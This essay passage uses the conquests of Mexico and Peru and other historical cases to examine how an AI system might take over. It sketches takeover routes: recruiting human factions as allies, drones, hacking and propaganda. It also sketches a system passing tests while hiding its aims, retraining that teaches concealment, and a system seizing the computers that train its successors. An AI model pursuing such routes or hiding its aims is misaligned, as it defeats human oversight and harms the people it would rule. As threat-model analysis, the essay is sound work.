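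Kokotajlo argues against a simple model of takeover, which he describes in a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. In this model, an AI system starts in a laboratory with very little money and no army. To win, it has to become stronger than the rest of the world combined, which would take godlike intelligence or technology.

In his own model, military takeover is "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A would-be ruler convinces them by winning battles and by offering a better Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Colonels deciding whether to join a coup face much the same choice. The conqueror does not have to fight everyone at once, and each victory can bring new allies for the next battle.

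For example, suppose a region has ten rival towns of equal strength, and a newcomer is 1.2 times as strong as any one of them. In each battle the newcomer loses a fifth of its strength, then recruits half of the defeated town's. After the first victory it has 1.46 times a town's strength (0.8 × 1.2 + 0.5), and after the ninth about 2.3 times. It can beat all ten towns one after another, even though it always has less than a quarter of their combined initial strength and they would have easily defeated it if they had joined forces at the start.

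The conquests are therefore good evidence that a conqueror can start out much weaker than everyone else put together, but not that a small force can beat a large, united one, because by the final siege Cortés's side may have been as big as the Aztecs'. An estimate of an AI system's strength should account for the people who might fight for it and how likely its opponents are to stay divided.

Kokotajlo infers that an AI takeover might not need any new physical technology. Better software for piloting drones, breaking into computers and producing propaganda could be enough. He imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the side with advisers wins and the advisers become the real rulers.

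### Whose war was it?

Many historians would object to describing these conquests as victories by small forces. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge indigenous empires. By Kokotajlo's own figures, between one in 80 and one in 200 of the soldiers besieging Tenochtitlan were Spanish.

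Stefan Rinke, one of the historians Dyck reviews, treats the siege as the culmination of a larger war among the region's peoples. The Totonacs and Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards to advance their own political goals. Matthew Restall, another of those historians, now regrets the phrase "native allies" because local leaders often initiated the alliances. Indigenous soldiers also did much of the fighting elsewhere. Tlaxcalans and other peoples from central Mexico far outnumbered the Spaniards who invaded Guatemala, and thousands of Cañari warriors marched with a Spanish captain in the northern Inca lands.

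Tlaxcala had long fought the Aztecs without overthrowing them, so the Spaniards must have contributed to the Aztecs' defeat. But a Tlaxcalan commander in 1521 could reasonably have thought that he was winning his own war with some foreign help. According to an informal essay, *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, the Tlaxcalans gained exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms. The Spaniards still broke their treaties with their allies and claimed the whole region. A government or party that accepted an AI system's help against its rivals could similarly misjudge who was using whom.

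### How modest was the advantage?

After the post attracted attention, Kokotajlo published a list of forecasts, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, and scored them once he had read William Prescott's histories of the two Spanish conquests. He concluded that horses mattered most in Mexico, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. A small fleet the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan was extremely important and perhaps necessary.

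Some evidence supports his view that the technological gap was not overwhelming. Many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and the expedition was nearly destroyed several times. The Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. However, one reader of the post cited a military historian who places indigenous American military technology thousands of years behind that of Europe and Asia. The Aztecs had never faced cavalry, and they never quite learned to use pikes, which were probably their best defence against it. If the gap was that large, the conquest of Mexico is weak evidence of what a modest advantage can achieve.

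The evidence for superior diplomacy is also stronger in Peru than in Mexico. Before setting out, Pizarro interviewed Cortés, whereas the Incas had heard nothing about the fall of the Aztecs. They let Pizarro through their defences, and Atahualpa's party walked unarmed into the ambush. Kokotajlo had estimated a 65% chance that he would find the Aztecs had a similar disadvantage, but after reading Prescott he marked the question "unclear". The Aztecs had excellent intelligence about Cortés from the moment he entered their territory. Even with hindsight it is hard to say what Moctezuma should have done, since killing Cortés might have gained the Aztecs time or provoked a worse reprisal.

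The Itza, a Maya people in what is now northern Guatemala, provide a partial test of whether experience with Europeans mattered. Beach (2016) observes in *The Itza* that most indigenous states had no chance to study the Europeans before losing their capitals. The Itza also suffered the epidemics, but no Spanish army arrived soon after. They had time to learn how dangerous the Spaniards were and how to avoid, deflect or defeat them, and they stayed independent until the end of the seventeenth century. Their remote position in the forest probably also helped.

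Experienced invaders could also fail. Pedro de Alvarado had already fought in Guatemala when he led an expedition into the northern Inca empire in 1534. His men plundered the local people, many died crossing the Andes in the snow, and he arrived to find that another Spaniard had already claimed Quito.

### The dispute over disease

Matthew Barnett objected that Kokotajlo's post hardly mentioned disease. He thought the main cause of the American conquests was smallpox and other diseases from across the Atlantic, to which the local people had no immunity. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. Around 1526 it killed the emperor, Huayna Capac, and then his chosen heir, and the civil war followed. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases. Europeans did not conquer most of it until the late nineteenth century, even though many African societies had technology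 no better than that of the Aztecs and Incas.

Kokotajlo answered that disease had nothing to do with Afonso's success. Moreover, if an epidemic cuts a region's strength by 90% and an invader then takes over that region, which is 10,000 times its size, the feat is equivalent to taking over a healthy region 1,000 times the invader's size, which is still remarkable. If tropical disease kept Europeans out of Africa, their failure there does not show that their other advantages were too small.

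Barnett argued that a society that loses 90% of its people loses more than 90% of its strength. Its commanders may be dead, its fields untended and many of its survivors blind or sick, so it may be unable to organise any defence. Kokotajlo thought the deaths at the time were closer to 50%. He compared them to the Black Death, which he did not believe had let small bands of adventurers take over European states. Someone suggested settling the question by surveying what happened to other civilisations that lost most of their people, but such cases are rare.

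Kokotajlo at first added a caveat to the post, limiting its main claim to "times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later withdrew the caveat, saying that he had read three giant history books and that his original claims were correct.

Kokotajlo's scored predictions are more cautious. In Prescott's account, Cortés ruled Mexico through Moctezuma for several months before smallpox arrived, and the disease then killed Tlaxcalans as well as Aztecs. From this, Kokotajlo concluded that Cortés would have had a better than 10% chance of winning without the epidemic, and possibly better than 50%. Even a 10% chance would support his claim that such conquests are "occasionally" possible, but it would also mean that disease made a very large difference.

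Prescott, who published in the 1840s, is also a weak source. Dyck criticises the tradition Prescott founded for treating Europeans as the main actors and indigenous peoples as enemies or victims, and adds that many histories of the conquest simply rework Cortés's own letters. Cortés had strong reasons to exaggerate how firmly he had ruled through his hostage.

The evidence on Mexico favours Kokotajlo, at least on how the conquest began. Cortés had seized the emperor and found allies before smallpox struck, and those allies had political reasons for joining him. The evidence on Peru favours Barnett, because an epidemic and a civil war had already divided the empire when Pizarro entered it. Kokotajlo's caveat fits Peru well, and he should probably have kept it. The historians Dyck reviews would not fully support either view, because they give less weight to technology and disease and more to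 alliances.

Disease probably mattered most after the fighting. *Pandemic Spikes and Broken Spears* (Diaz-Cayeros, Espinosa-Balbuena and Jha, 2022) cites estimates that central Mexico's population fell from 11 million at the time of the conquest to between 1.4 and 2 million by about 1605, though the numbers remain disputed. In the 1,093 settlements studied, the average population fell from 2,377 to 128 by 1646. Much of this collapse came decades after Tenochtitlan fell, too late to explain the Spanish victory, but it helps explain why nobody later drove the Spaniards out.

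### Ports instead of empires

Afonso is the only one of the three who won without an epidemic, but he wanted to hold strategic ports and keep other traders out, not conquer an empire. Some of these ports were still serious conquests, since Malacca was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than he had. The monsoon also helped him, because its winds blow from the south-west for half the year and from the north-east for the other half, which kept merchant ships to a predictable timetable.

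Afonso's plan was still incomplete in 1513, although Kokotajlo says he had completed it by then. That year Afonso attacked Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and failed to take it, so merchants could still send goods to Egypt by that route. A commenter on Kokotajlo's predictions described the Portuguese as one very minor power among many in India, with a tenuous hold on the East African coast and almost no influence in China.

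Afonso was like a company that makes an essential part for everyone else's machines. He could block or tax some of the trade of much larger states, but he could not tell their subjects what to do. His success shows that a small force can take valuable bottlenecks from richer, well-armed opponents, but not that it can rule them.

### When was Mexico conquered?

The same commenter made the more basic objection that a few Europeans did not conquer the Americas. He argued that Cortés and Pizarro destroyed two unpopular and fairly new empires with the help of local allies, and had nothing like the control that Nazi Germany had over Poland or France. Kokotajlo replied that by this standard Alexander did not conquer Persia either. In his view, people have been conquered once they no longer have a realistic chance of throwing the invader out, even if the invader takes a long time to "actually" control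 most of them, as the Spanish did, and the worst consequences take a century to arrive.

This is his point of no return applied to the sixteenth century. It makes sense as a deadline for resistance, but it is hard to date. In August 1521 Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards among tens of thousands of allied warriors, who could have overwhelmed him if they had agreed to. Former allies did turn on the Spaniards in Guatemala, where the Kaqchikel Maya rebelled twice. The date also depends on who counts as the invader. The Aztecs had a realistic chance of defeating Cortés until at least 1520, when they nearly did. But if the invader was Spain, with more ships and diseases on the way, they may have lost that chance before Cortés landed.

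Restall calls the belief that the Spanish quickly finished their conquest the "myth of completion". According to Dyck's summary of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the conquest remained incomplete throughout the sixteenth century, and many indigenous communities survived severe depopulation without falling apart. Restall proposes seeing the conquest as "a native civil war resulting in an incomplete Spanish domination" (quoted by SuperSummary).

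A review in Times Higher Education, *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), said that Restall sometimes attacks straw men and that earlier historians had already debunked many of the myths he attacks. The criticism seems fair for the crudest myths, such as the inferiority of indigenous people, but the myth of completion persists. For example, Kokotajlo's post says that two years after Cortés invaded Mexico, "he ruled the place".

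Some indigenous states survived for decades or centuries after the famous Spanish victories. Manco Inca and his successors held out at Vilcabamba, in the mountains beyond Cuzco, until a Spanish force took it in 1572, 40 years after Pizarro arrived. Spanish troops captured Nojpeten, the island capital of the Itza, on 13 March 1697, almost 176 years after the fall of Tenochtitlan. According to Stanford University Press' *The Conquest of the Last Maya Kingdom*, years of further struggle followed. The Mapuche, in what is now southern Chile, were still independent when Spanish rule ended in the rest of the country in the early nineteenth century. The Chilean army defeated them only in the 1880s.

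Spain may have been strong enough to conquer some of these holdouts, but rough country with few people and little to tax was often not worth the cost of an expedition. A map of what a controller governs can therefore understate what it could take if it tried.

### Mexico in 1521 and a century later

The table gives scores for Mexico on the five dimensions of control in 1521 and 1621. The scores are rough judgements. The controller in 1521 was Cortés and his company, but by 1621 it was the Spanish Crown, which had sent a viceroy to govern in 1535 and was taking back the powers it had given to the early settlers.

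| Dimension | Cortés's company, late 1521 | The Spanish Crown, about 1621 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Low: the ruined capital and the area around it | High in central and southern Mexico, lower in the north |
| Depth | Low: tribute and labour, through local rulers | Medium: royal taxes and courts, but much local self-rule |
| Exclusivity | Low: allied armies about 100 times larger | Fairly high: no rival army, but a risk of revolt |
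| Independence | Almost none | Low: indigenous people still do most of the work |
| Durability | Untested | High: a century old, with two more to come |

The Spaniards did not speak the local languages at first, so they left many local rulers in place and reused existing systems of tribute and forced labour. For many towns, the main change was which empire ruled them. The Spaniards had a list of what each town owed the Aztecs, which scholars believe came from Moctezuma.

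The Crown then relied on the *encomienda*, which gave Spanish settlers the right to collect taxes and labour from the people of a particular area. According to Broadstreet's *From Conquest to Centralization*, the Crown accepted the loss of revenue and control because ruling directly would have meant paying for officials and policing the territory itself, where revolts were common. Bernal Díaz, a chronicler of the conquest, took part in several campaigns against people who refused to pay. Garfias and Sellars (2017) link the later move to direct rule to the collapse of the population, which reduced the risk of rebellion and gave local elites less reason to resist.

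In 1521, Cortés's army had about one Spaniard for every 11,000 people in central Mexico. At the ratio of enforcers to residents in Malaya and Northern Ireland, controlling 11 million people would have taken 220,000 enforcers. By about 1605, the region had perhaps 200,000 people of European, African or mixed descent and at most 1.4 million indigenous people, so roughly one person in eight was not indigenous. Many of the non-indigenous people were enslaved and had no reason to defend the Crown. Even so, the Crown's position was far stronger than Cortés's had been, more because of epidemics than because of any strategy of his.

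Royal courts also increased the depth of the Crown's control. From the 1590s, the General Indian Court heard indigenous people's claims. *Justice as Checks and Balances* (2021) uses the court's records to study how the Crown took over the administration of justice. Villagers who brought their disputes to a royal judge accepted the Crown's authority, but they also used the courts to limit what settlers could take from them.

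Independence rose least. The colony's most valuable processed product was cochineal, a red dye made from a fragile domesticated insect. Raising the insects took so much skill and care that plantation owners could not easily force people to do it, and foreign spies failed to transplant them overseas, so indigenous people kept control of production. Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues find that towns which made cochineal at the time of the conquest were five times less likely to disappear in any given year than similar towns, and their populations were 1.7 times larger at the end of the colonial period. Towns that had mined gold had no such population advantage, since Spaniards could seize a mine and watch the people working in it. A chip technician whose work cameras cannot check would have the same kind of protection as the cochineal growers.

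Spanish rule lasted 300 years, and in the late eighteenth century the Crown tightened its control by collecting more revenue and centralising its authority further. Broadstreet's *When State Building Backfires* argues that these reforms weakened the regime when later shocks tested the ties between the Crown, local elites and commoners. A revolt led by the priest Miguel Hidalgo broke out in 1810, and Mexico became independent in 1821. A controller's score for depth can therefore rise while its score for durability falls.

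### From toppling a ruler to governing a country

The conquests support Kokotajlo's claim that a newcomer does not need to be stronger than everyone else to topple a ruler. It can succeed if the ruler has enemies who will do most of the fighting. A government worried about AI takeover therefore has reason to watch for human factions that might gain from an AI ally, as well as for AI systems that could win alone.

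The small force did not go on to hold complete control in any of the three cases. Cortés could not have held central Mexico in 1521 without the armies that had taken it for him, and the Crown later governed it instead of him. Pizarro's side relied on puppet emperors and took 40 years to defeat the last Inca state. Afonso never tried to govern the lands behind most of his ports.

An AI system might shorten this process by building machines to replace its allies, which no conquistador could do. It could then become independent of them within years, without waiting for epidemics or immigration to change the population. How likely that is depends on robots, chip factories and power stations, and the history of Mexico provides no evidence about those.

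## Indirect rule, assimilation and the limits of historical comparison

Spain took about a century to govern central Mexico firmly and never stopped relying on indigenous labour. Four other conquests left good records of what the conquerors gained and when. The records are a land survey for England, the numbers of officials and soldiers for British India, the Manchu rulers' appointments and language for China, and, for the United States, the acreage Native Americans lost and the schools their children attended.

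### Norman England

William of Normandy won the battle of Hastings and took the English crown in 1066. In 1086 his officials surveyed most of the kingdom for what became Domesday Book. They asked who had held each estate before the conquest, who held it now and what it was worth, so historians can compare estates before and after the conquest.

By 1086 English people held only about 5% of the land south of the River Tees. Only two Englishmen, Thurkil of Arden and Colswein of Lincoln, still held large estates directly from the king. William the Conqueror had at first let many English landowners keep their estates if they submitted, but a series of revolts gave him reason to confiscate the land. Settlers from Normandy and nearby regions numbered perhaps 8,000, or about 0.4% of a population of roughly two million.

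The 5% figure applies only to the top of a chain of landholding. Further down, many English people held land as tenants of the new lords, and English peasants did nearly all the farming. William also kept the shires, local courts, coinage and land tax, because the kingdom he had seized was already good at raising money. The survey itself relied on the conquered English, who made up half the jurors who swore to its accuracy in Cambridgeshire.

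Top offices changed hands about as fast as the land. No Englishman held an earldom after 1076, and the last English bishop appointed before the conquest died in 1095. But English eventually replaced the French that the new nobles spoke, though it took in thousands of French words. A statute in 1362 required courts to hear cases in English because so few people understood French. Henry IV, who became king in 1399, was the first ruler since the conquest whose mother tongue was English.

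### British India

The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765 and governed much of India until the Crown took over in 1858. By 1901 India had about 294 million people, and the Indian Civil Service, which filled the senior posts, had about 1,000 members, nearly all British.

The British managed this through indirect rule, in which a conqueror leaves local rulers and institutions in place and governs through them. Princes still ruled more than a fifth of the population, but a British official at court advised them and the British controlled their foreign relations. In Bengal, landowners called *zamindars* collected rent from the peasants and paid the government a fixed sum. Elsewhere, Indian clerks and policemen did most of the daily work. Griffiths (2025), discussing *Before Colonization*, his book with Charles Butcher,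 notes that other colonial regimes also sometimes drew on the institutions of earlier rulers. The ratio of officials to people is therefore a better measure of how much the British delegated than of how firmly they ruled.

The army was the weak point. In 1857 only about one in six of its soldiers was European, roughly 45,000 compared with 230,000 Indians. That May, Indian soldiers at Meerut mutinied and marched on Delhi. They had heard that new rifle cartridges were greased with cow and pig fat, which offended Hindus and Muslims. Many of the soldiers also came from Awadh, a kingdom the Company had annexed the year before. Most of the Bengal army mutinied or was disarmed, and the British lost control of much of northern India for months.

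The British won back control with reinforcements from Britain and with other Indian soldiers. The armies of Madras and Bombay mostly stayed loyal, and Sikhs and Gurkhas helped to retake Delhi. A ruler can therefore depend heavily on the people it rules and still survive if they belong to groups that are unlikely to refuse orders together. The British understood this, and afterwards they raised the European share of the army to about one in three, kept most of the artillery in European hands, recruited from more varied groups and stopped annexing princely states.

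Colonial rulers had less success in shaping beliefs. In 1835 the British official Thomas Macaulay proposed educating a class of people "Indian in blood and colour, but English in taste". Fifty years later, English-educated lawyers and journalists helped found the Indian National Congress, which used British ideas about law and representation to argue against British rule. By independence in 1947, about half of the Indian Civil Service was Indian.

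### Qing China

Manchu armies from north-east of the Great Wall took Beijing in 1644, and their dynasty, the Qing, lasted until 1912. The Manchus were perhaps 1% of the population. In 1645 they ordered Han Chinese men to shave their foreheads and wear the rest of their hair in a braid, on pain of death. Each of the six central ministries had two heads, one Manchu and one Han. But most county magistrates were Han, and they qualified by passing examinations on the Confucian classics. By the nineteenth century most Manchus spoke Chinese in daily life.

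Historians disagree about whether Chinese society absorbed its Manchu rulers. Ping-ti Ho argued in 1967 that the Qing dynasty owed its success to sinicization, the adoption of Chinese language, institutions and Confucian culture. Evelyn Rawski replied in 1996 that it owed more to ruling different peoples in different ways. The emperor was a khan to Mongols, for example, and a patron of Buddhism to Tibetans. She drew on Manchu-language documents that earlier scholars had neglected. Ho responded in 1998 that she had posed a false choice, since an emperor could adopt Chinese ways and still keep his ties with Mongolia and Tibet.

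Ho seems right about how the Qing governed most of their subjects, and Rawski about how they held the rest of the empire, but neither point establishes who had power. A Manchu who spoke only Chinese could still live in a separate garrison quarter, draw a hereditary stipend and compete for a reserved post. During the 1911 revolution, rebels in Xi'an could still identify the Manchus, and they killed thousands of them. The larger shift in power had come earlier and had little to do with culture. To defeat the Taiping rebellion of 1850–64, the court had to rely on armies that Han officials raised in their own provinces.

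AI systems learn from human writing, so they use human languages and know human customs from the start. The Manchu case suggests that this familiarity is poor evidence about who is in charge.

### Native Americans and the United States

The Dawes Act of 1887 let the American president divide tribal reservations into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family. The government held each plot in trust, usually for 25 years, and sold much of the remaining "surplus" land to settlers. Once families had full ownership, many sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy.

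Supporters of the Act expected private property to turn Native Americans into farmers who lived like their white neighbours. Boarding schools had the same purpose. Richard Henry Pratt, an army officer who founded the Carlisle school in Pennsylvania in 1879, described the aim as "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man". Staff cut the children's hair, gave them English names and punished them for speaking their own languages. In 2024 the US Department of the Interior counted 417 federal schools that had operated between 1819 and 1969, and at least 973 deaths among their pupils.

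The schools did lasting damage, and many Native languages now have few speakers or none. But the schools did not end tribal identity. The federal government now recognizes more than 570 tribes, which have their own governments. Pupils from different peoples also learned a common language, and some former pupils helped to lead the Society of American Indians, founded in 1911 to campaign for Native rights. Few conquerors have been better placed than the United States to change what people believed about themselves. By 1900 it had more than 300 inhabitants for every Native American, and it controlled the land, the courts and the schools.

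An AI system that talked to every child for hours a day would have far more contact with them than a school does, but it is unclear whether this would make the system more persuasive or only make children resent it more.

### Offices, property, labour and beliefs

In these cases, control of offices, property, labour and beliefs arrived at different times, and some of it never arrived.

| | Offices | Property | Labour | Beliefs |
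|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norman England | Nearly all top posts within 30 years | About 95% of land south of the Tees within 20 years | English peasants, largely under existing customs | Rulers eventually adopted English |
| British India | Senior posts, with Indians below | Much left with Indian landowners, who paid tax | Much of the army refused in 1857 | English education helped the independence movement |
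| Qing China | Half the top ministry posts | Mostly left with Han owners | Han officials, and later Han armies | Hairstyle imposed, but rulers adopted Chinese |
| Native Americans | Federal agents over the reservations | About two-thirds of remaining land in 47 years | Little needed | Languages badly damaged, identity survived |

A single score for depth would hide these differences. The Normans and the British both held the top offices, but the Normans replaced the landowners and the British mostly taxed them.

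Much of the difference comes from what the conquerors wanted. Britain wanted revenue and soldiers, so it had reason to keep Indians on the land and at work. American settlers wanted the land, and they could farm it without its previous owners. Bales draws a similar distinction between AI systems that would seek power over people and systems that would only take resources people need. British India would be the closer comparison for an AI system that wanted human work, and the Dawes Act would be closer for one that wanted land and electricity.

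### How often states die

Historians have written about these four conquests partly because the conquerors won, so a base rate (how often something happens in a defined group of cases) is a better guide to what usually happens. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal compiled one for state death, which occurs when one state takes over another or a state breaks up into new ones. Her definition covers peaceful union as well as conquest, colonisation and prolonged occupation.

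Linda Kinstler's Hebrew essay *How States Die* (2026) reports that 66 of the 207 states in Fazal's data (32%) had died by 2000, most of them violently. Fazal's *State Death* (2007) points out that about half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. The rates differ because many of the 207 states formed later and had less time in which to die.

The date matters even more. Not Even Past's *Putin's Effort to Make Conquest Acceptable Again* reports a count by Fazal in which large countries conquered small ones about once every three years on average between the French Revolution and the Second World War. Fazal (2004) found in *State Death in the International System* that violent state death almost ceased after 1945. She credits an international norm against conquest that the United States has supported, and warns that conquest could become common again if American power or preferences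 changed. Her count also leaves out partial conquests, so it would exclude Russia's claimed annexation of almost a fifth of Ukraine in 2022, because Ukraine survived as a state.

Fazal found only a tenuous relationship between a state's strength and its survival. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer and gain an advantage, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Douglas Lemke's book, also called *How States Die*, covers both recognised states and territories that govern themselves without diplomatic recognition. According to a review from PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, he finds that conflict often strengthens these territories, as it does recognised states, and that defeat makes them more likely to die. The norm against conquest seems to have protected them more than it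 protected sovereign states. Fazal's result is further reason to doubt that a share of wealth or soldiers predicts control, although no state in these data was as far ahead of its rivals as AI systems are in some forecasts.

### The states that nobody counted

These rates depend on which states are counted. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* adds 100 states that earlier lists left out, for a total of 363. It counts 134 states in 1816. The number then fell steeply through conquest, unification and accession, reaching its lowest point in 1912. Griffiths says that most statistical research on nineteenth-century war and diplomacy uses only about a tenth of the states that existed. The rest were mostly in Africa and Asia, and they had largely disappeared by the early twentieth century.

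This is selection bias, and it could be very large. Suppose a list has 50 states, of which 25 died, and omits 450 others, of which 400 died. The list gives a death rate of 50%, but the true rate is 425 out of 500, or 85%. According to Kinstler, Fazal notes that her data exclude indigenous nations, and that including them would make state death look far more common in North America and Australia. The omitted states were often those facing an opponent with much better technology, so the usual figures may be most misleading for the comparison with AI.

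Even a full count would measure only part of control. A state's land, courts and language may outlive it, as they did in England. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* could give a better base rate for durability because it records when states formed and ended, from Egypt's first dynasty, around 3100 BC, to 2021. An earlier list of empires stopped at AD 600, and another study covered only 22 Chinese dynasties. But how long a regime lasts can be a poor measure of how long its conquest lasts. The Norman royal line ended in 1154, but the English landowners did not get their estates back.

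### How often occupations succeed

David Edelstein's *Occupational Hazards* (2004) asks how often military occupations succeed. He defines occupation as a state's temporary control of territory that it does not claim permanently. This excludes colonies and annexations. It also excludes Germany's wartime control of France, because Germany intended to stay. He counts an occupation as a success if the occupier's interests remain secure long after its troops leave and the results justify the expense and losses.

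Of the 24 completed occupations since the Napoleonic Wars that Edelstein judged, seven mostly succeeded (29%), four had mixed results and 13 mostly failed. Six of the seven successes came at the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War. The seventh was the occupation of France after Napoleon's defeat. Edelstein accepts that his judgements are subjective but doubts that changing a few would alter the pattern. His later book covers 26 cases, according to the Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards*.

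He attributes the failures to a dilemma. Occupations usually need years to work, but the longer they last, the more the population resents them and the more the occupier wants to go home. The American occupation of Haiti lasted from 1915 to 1934 and still failed. Three conditions can give an occupation more time: the population sees that it needs help, it fears the same enemy as the occupier, and it believes the occupier's promise to leave. Japan after 1945 met all three. Its cities were in ruins, it feared the Soviet Union, and the Americans reduced opposition by keeping the emperor as a symbol. Even so, the occupation began with 450,000 troops and took almost seven years. Five of the seven occupations where people wanted help succeeded, while 11 of the 13 where they did not need it failed.

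Edelstein's 29% covers only occupiers who meant to leave, so it doesn't measure the chance that a conqueror will keep control. His definition excludes all four of the conquests above, as well as any AI system that meant to rule permanently. His explanation is more useful than his percentage, though applying it to AI goes beyond his evidence. People who depended on AI systems to run hospitals and power grids might feel that they needed them, and a government afraid of a foreign rival might welcome their protection, but a promise to leave would be harder to believe. Resistance also worked in Edelstein's cases partly because the occupiers had homes to return to and voters who were tired of paying for the occupation, and an AI system might have neither.

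### What an analogy can prove

Anyone who wants a particular success rate for AI takeover can get it by choosing which historical cases to count. Occupations succeeded 29% of the time in Edelstein's data, while coup attempts succeeded about half the time in Powell and Thyne's. Neither dataset was collected with AI in mind, and there is no neutral way to decide which group an AI takeover would belong to.

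Barnett, who had argued with Kokotajlo about smallpox, goes further in *Against Most AI Risk Analogies* and proposes that people use far fewer analogies rather than look for better ones. He thinks people often mistake analogies for arguments, and that analogies can give the impression of a specific, credible model of AI when nobody has one. People who worry about AI readily explain why it is not like Google Maps, which programmers designed line by line. He asks why they don't examine their own comparisons, such as the one between humans and chimpanzees, as strictly.

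*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* sets out the logic of arguments from analogy. If B leads to C, and A is sufficiently like B in the relevant ways, then A leads to C. Whether such an argument holds depends on which similarities are relevant.

Ze Shen Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers Chile's coup of 11 September 1973 as a precedent for sudden loss of control to AI. Six months before the coup, President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44%, from 36% in 1970. The armed forces overthrew him anyway, and 17 years of dictatorship followed. Chin acknowledges that humans carried out the whole coup, but thinks a sufficiently autonomous AI system might one day organise something similar by coordinating people remotely.

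A government with growing public support can still lose power within a day if an organisation it depends on stops obeying. The same would apply to a country whose army ran on AI. But the coup against Allende does not show that an outsider could create such an organisation, because his opponents already commanded the army, navy, air force and national police. The coup also needed four commanders and thousands of soldiers to act together, whereas Chin describes sudden loss of control as the work of a single agent.

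The example is also drawn from coups that succeeded. In June of the same year, part of a Chilean tank regiment tried to overthrow Allende and failed within hours because the army's commander stayed loyal. The dictatorship was not permanent either, since its leader, Augusto Pinochet, lost a referendum in 1988 and left the presidency in 1990. Chile fairly illustrates how quickly control of a government can change hands, but it provides little evidence of whether an AI system could cause such a change or keep the power it gained.

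### Where AI differs from a conqueror

Historical comparisons are more useful when we ask which part of a conquest each difference between AI and past conquerors would change. Anyone who dislikes what history suggests can always say that AI is different, but that general objection would dismiss any precedent, including reassuring ones.

The ability to copy itself would mostly help an AI system keep control. Britain could not turn 1,000 trusted officials into a million, so it had to rely on Indian clerks, landowners and soldiers whose interests differed from its own. An AI system could run a copy of itself in every district office. But the copies would share the same flaws. In 1857 the Bengal army mutinied while the Madras army stayed loyal. With copies, a fault or hidden instruction that turned one against its controller might turn all of them.

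Speed would help with some kinds of control more than others. Software could take over a payments system in an afternoon, which might leave people no time to organise a response, but it could not build a power station that fast. Changing beliefs might take longer still, if a new outlook takes hold only when children grow up with it.

AI systems don't need food or settlers, so they would have no use for land as farmland and might have less reason than American settlers did to drive people off it. But Indian peasants and Mexican dye-growers had some protection because their rulers needed what they produced, and people would lose that protection if AI systems needed nothing from them. Settlers also marry local people. The descendants of William's followers became English partly through such marriages, and an AI system would have no descendants who could assimilate like this.

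An AI system depends on hardware that people build, which makes it weaker than most conquerors. The Normans could get food and horses in England, and the people who supplied them had no skills that the Normans could not replace. The specialists whom chip factories need are much harder to replace, so until robots can do their work, people have leverage over AI systems that the English never had over the Normans.

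The largest difference in people's favour is that they can inspect and retrain an AI system. The English could not test how William would behave or change his ambitions before he invaded. AI developers can test many copies of a system in invented situations and try to change its aims through retraining. But a system planning Bostrom's treacherous turn might pass the tests, and retraining might teach it to hide its aims instead of changing them. People would also need to keep control of the computers on which the system was stored and trained. An AI system that took those computers could decide what its successors wanted, and might then reshape people's beliefs, as the boarding schools tried to do.

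## Survey wordings, forecasting questions and warning signs

Inspecting and retraining an AI system would help only if people noticed a takeover before it was complete. Researchers try to get advance notice by asking experts how likely a takeover is and by looking for signs that AI systems are escaping human control. To do either, they first have to turn "takeover" into a question with a checkable answer or an event that a monitor could detect.

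### One question for two outcomes

The most widely quoted estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Its *FAQ* lists four rounds of its survey of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey's best-known question is how likely progress in AI is to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

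The wording covers durability ("permanent") and scope ("the human species"), but not exclusivity, independence or who is in control afterwards. "Similarly" limits the question to disempowerment on the scale of extinction, but respondents have to decide for themselves what that would be. One researcher might answer 10% because she thinks AI could kill everyone, and another might give the same answer because he expects a comfortable life under AI systems that nobody can remove. The results wouldn't show the difference. It is also unclear whether a permanent human dictatorship would count, since the dictator belongs to the human species.

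AI Impacts published its latest results in September 2026, based on answers researchers gave in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In 2023 the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A median can double while the mean barely moves if most people answer in round numbers. For example, if 51 of 101 people say 5% and 50 say 10%, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if one person switches from 5% to 10%. The new median is therefore weak evidence that researchers have become twice as worried.

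AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues. The answers were 21 months old when they were published and came before the incidents of 2026.

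Wording makes a large difference. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked some respondents a narrower version of the question, only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question, even though any outcome that fits the narrower version also fits the general one. IFLScience reported that the share of respondents who gave more than a 10% chance ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the versions.

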